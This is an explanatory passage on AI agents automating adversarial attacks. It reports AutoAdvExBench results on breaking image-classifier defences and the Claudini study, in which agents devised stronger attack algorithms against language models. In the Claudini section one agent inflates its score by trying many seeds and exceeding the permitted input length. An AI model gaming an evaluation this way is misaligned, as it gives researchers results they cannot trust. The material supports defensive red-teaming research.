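Language models can write code, so they are not confined to a fixed library. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defences for image classifiers without human help. An agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images so that the defended model misclassifies them. The test has 51 implementations from research papers and 24 rewritten as exercises for students. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered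 images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Research code broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Agents that could break a tidy version of a defence often failed on the original code. In an earlier version of the study, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), the best agent got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, attacked 13 successfully with a single-step attack, and broke 11 with an iterative attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not contain.

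Many of the failures were therefore programming errors, which are not evidence that the defences are robust. Others came from the familiar problem of masked gradients. In one case the agent replaced an operation that had no gradient with an invented one that only summed the pixels, which gave the search no useful direction. When a defence masked its gradients but still let the attack take steps, the agent never found the right fix. The scores are for models from 2024 and 2025, and they measure whether an agent can do what experts already do, not whether it can find a better attack.

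### Better algorithms from AI agents

In March 2026, *Claudini* reported that AI agents had devised algorithms for attacking language models, and that these algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The agents repeatedly read the earlier methods and results, wrote a new algorithm, tested it within a fixed amount of computation, and used the outcome to plan the next attempt.

Most of the improvement came from recombining known methods and tuning their settings. Agents that started with only one earlier method did much worse. New ideas were rare, and most were ways to escape local optima. Still, the agents improved on the existing methods by more than a conventional tuning program did, so the components of those methods could have produced much better results.

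An agent can also improve its score without improving the attack. Late in one run, an agent began trying many random seeds and exceeding the permitted input length. Its results on the training case became much better, but the gain did not carry over to new cases that the researchers had kept hidden from it.

One of the study's tests also had a known solution, like the cases built for GPT-2. The attacker had to make a model output a random sequence of tokens, and the input was long enough to contain the whole sequence. Only one of the four agents tested noticed that it could start from the target sequence. This shortcut gave a better result than any of the new general-purpose algorithms, so even the best of those had missed an available solution. The researchers excluded the shortcut from the main comparison because they wanted general methods.

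The evidence that heuristic attacks come close to the best possible attack is much weaker for language models than for small image classifiers. In UG100, a solver computed the smallest successful perturbation for most cases, so no later attack can widen the measured gap between the heuristic attacks and the true minimum. Nobody has computed a comparable optimum for a large language model, so researchers compare each attack with the best known ones, as they do with pools of attacks on large image networks. Matching the best existing methods in early 2026 showed only that an attack was close to the best tried so far, and a few hundred automated attempts were enough to beat those methods.

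*Claudini* treats its result as a lower bound on what such agents can do and recommends attacks by agents as the minimum test for any new defence. This is sensible because an agent, unlike a fixed set of attacks, can adapt to a defence. The study compared its algorithms only with other automated methods, so it does not show that they beat skilled people. The two most successful agents, built on models from different companies, independently arrived at the same basic algorithm. The researchers suggest that this algorithm may be a local optimum among attack algorithms.
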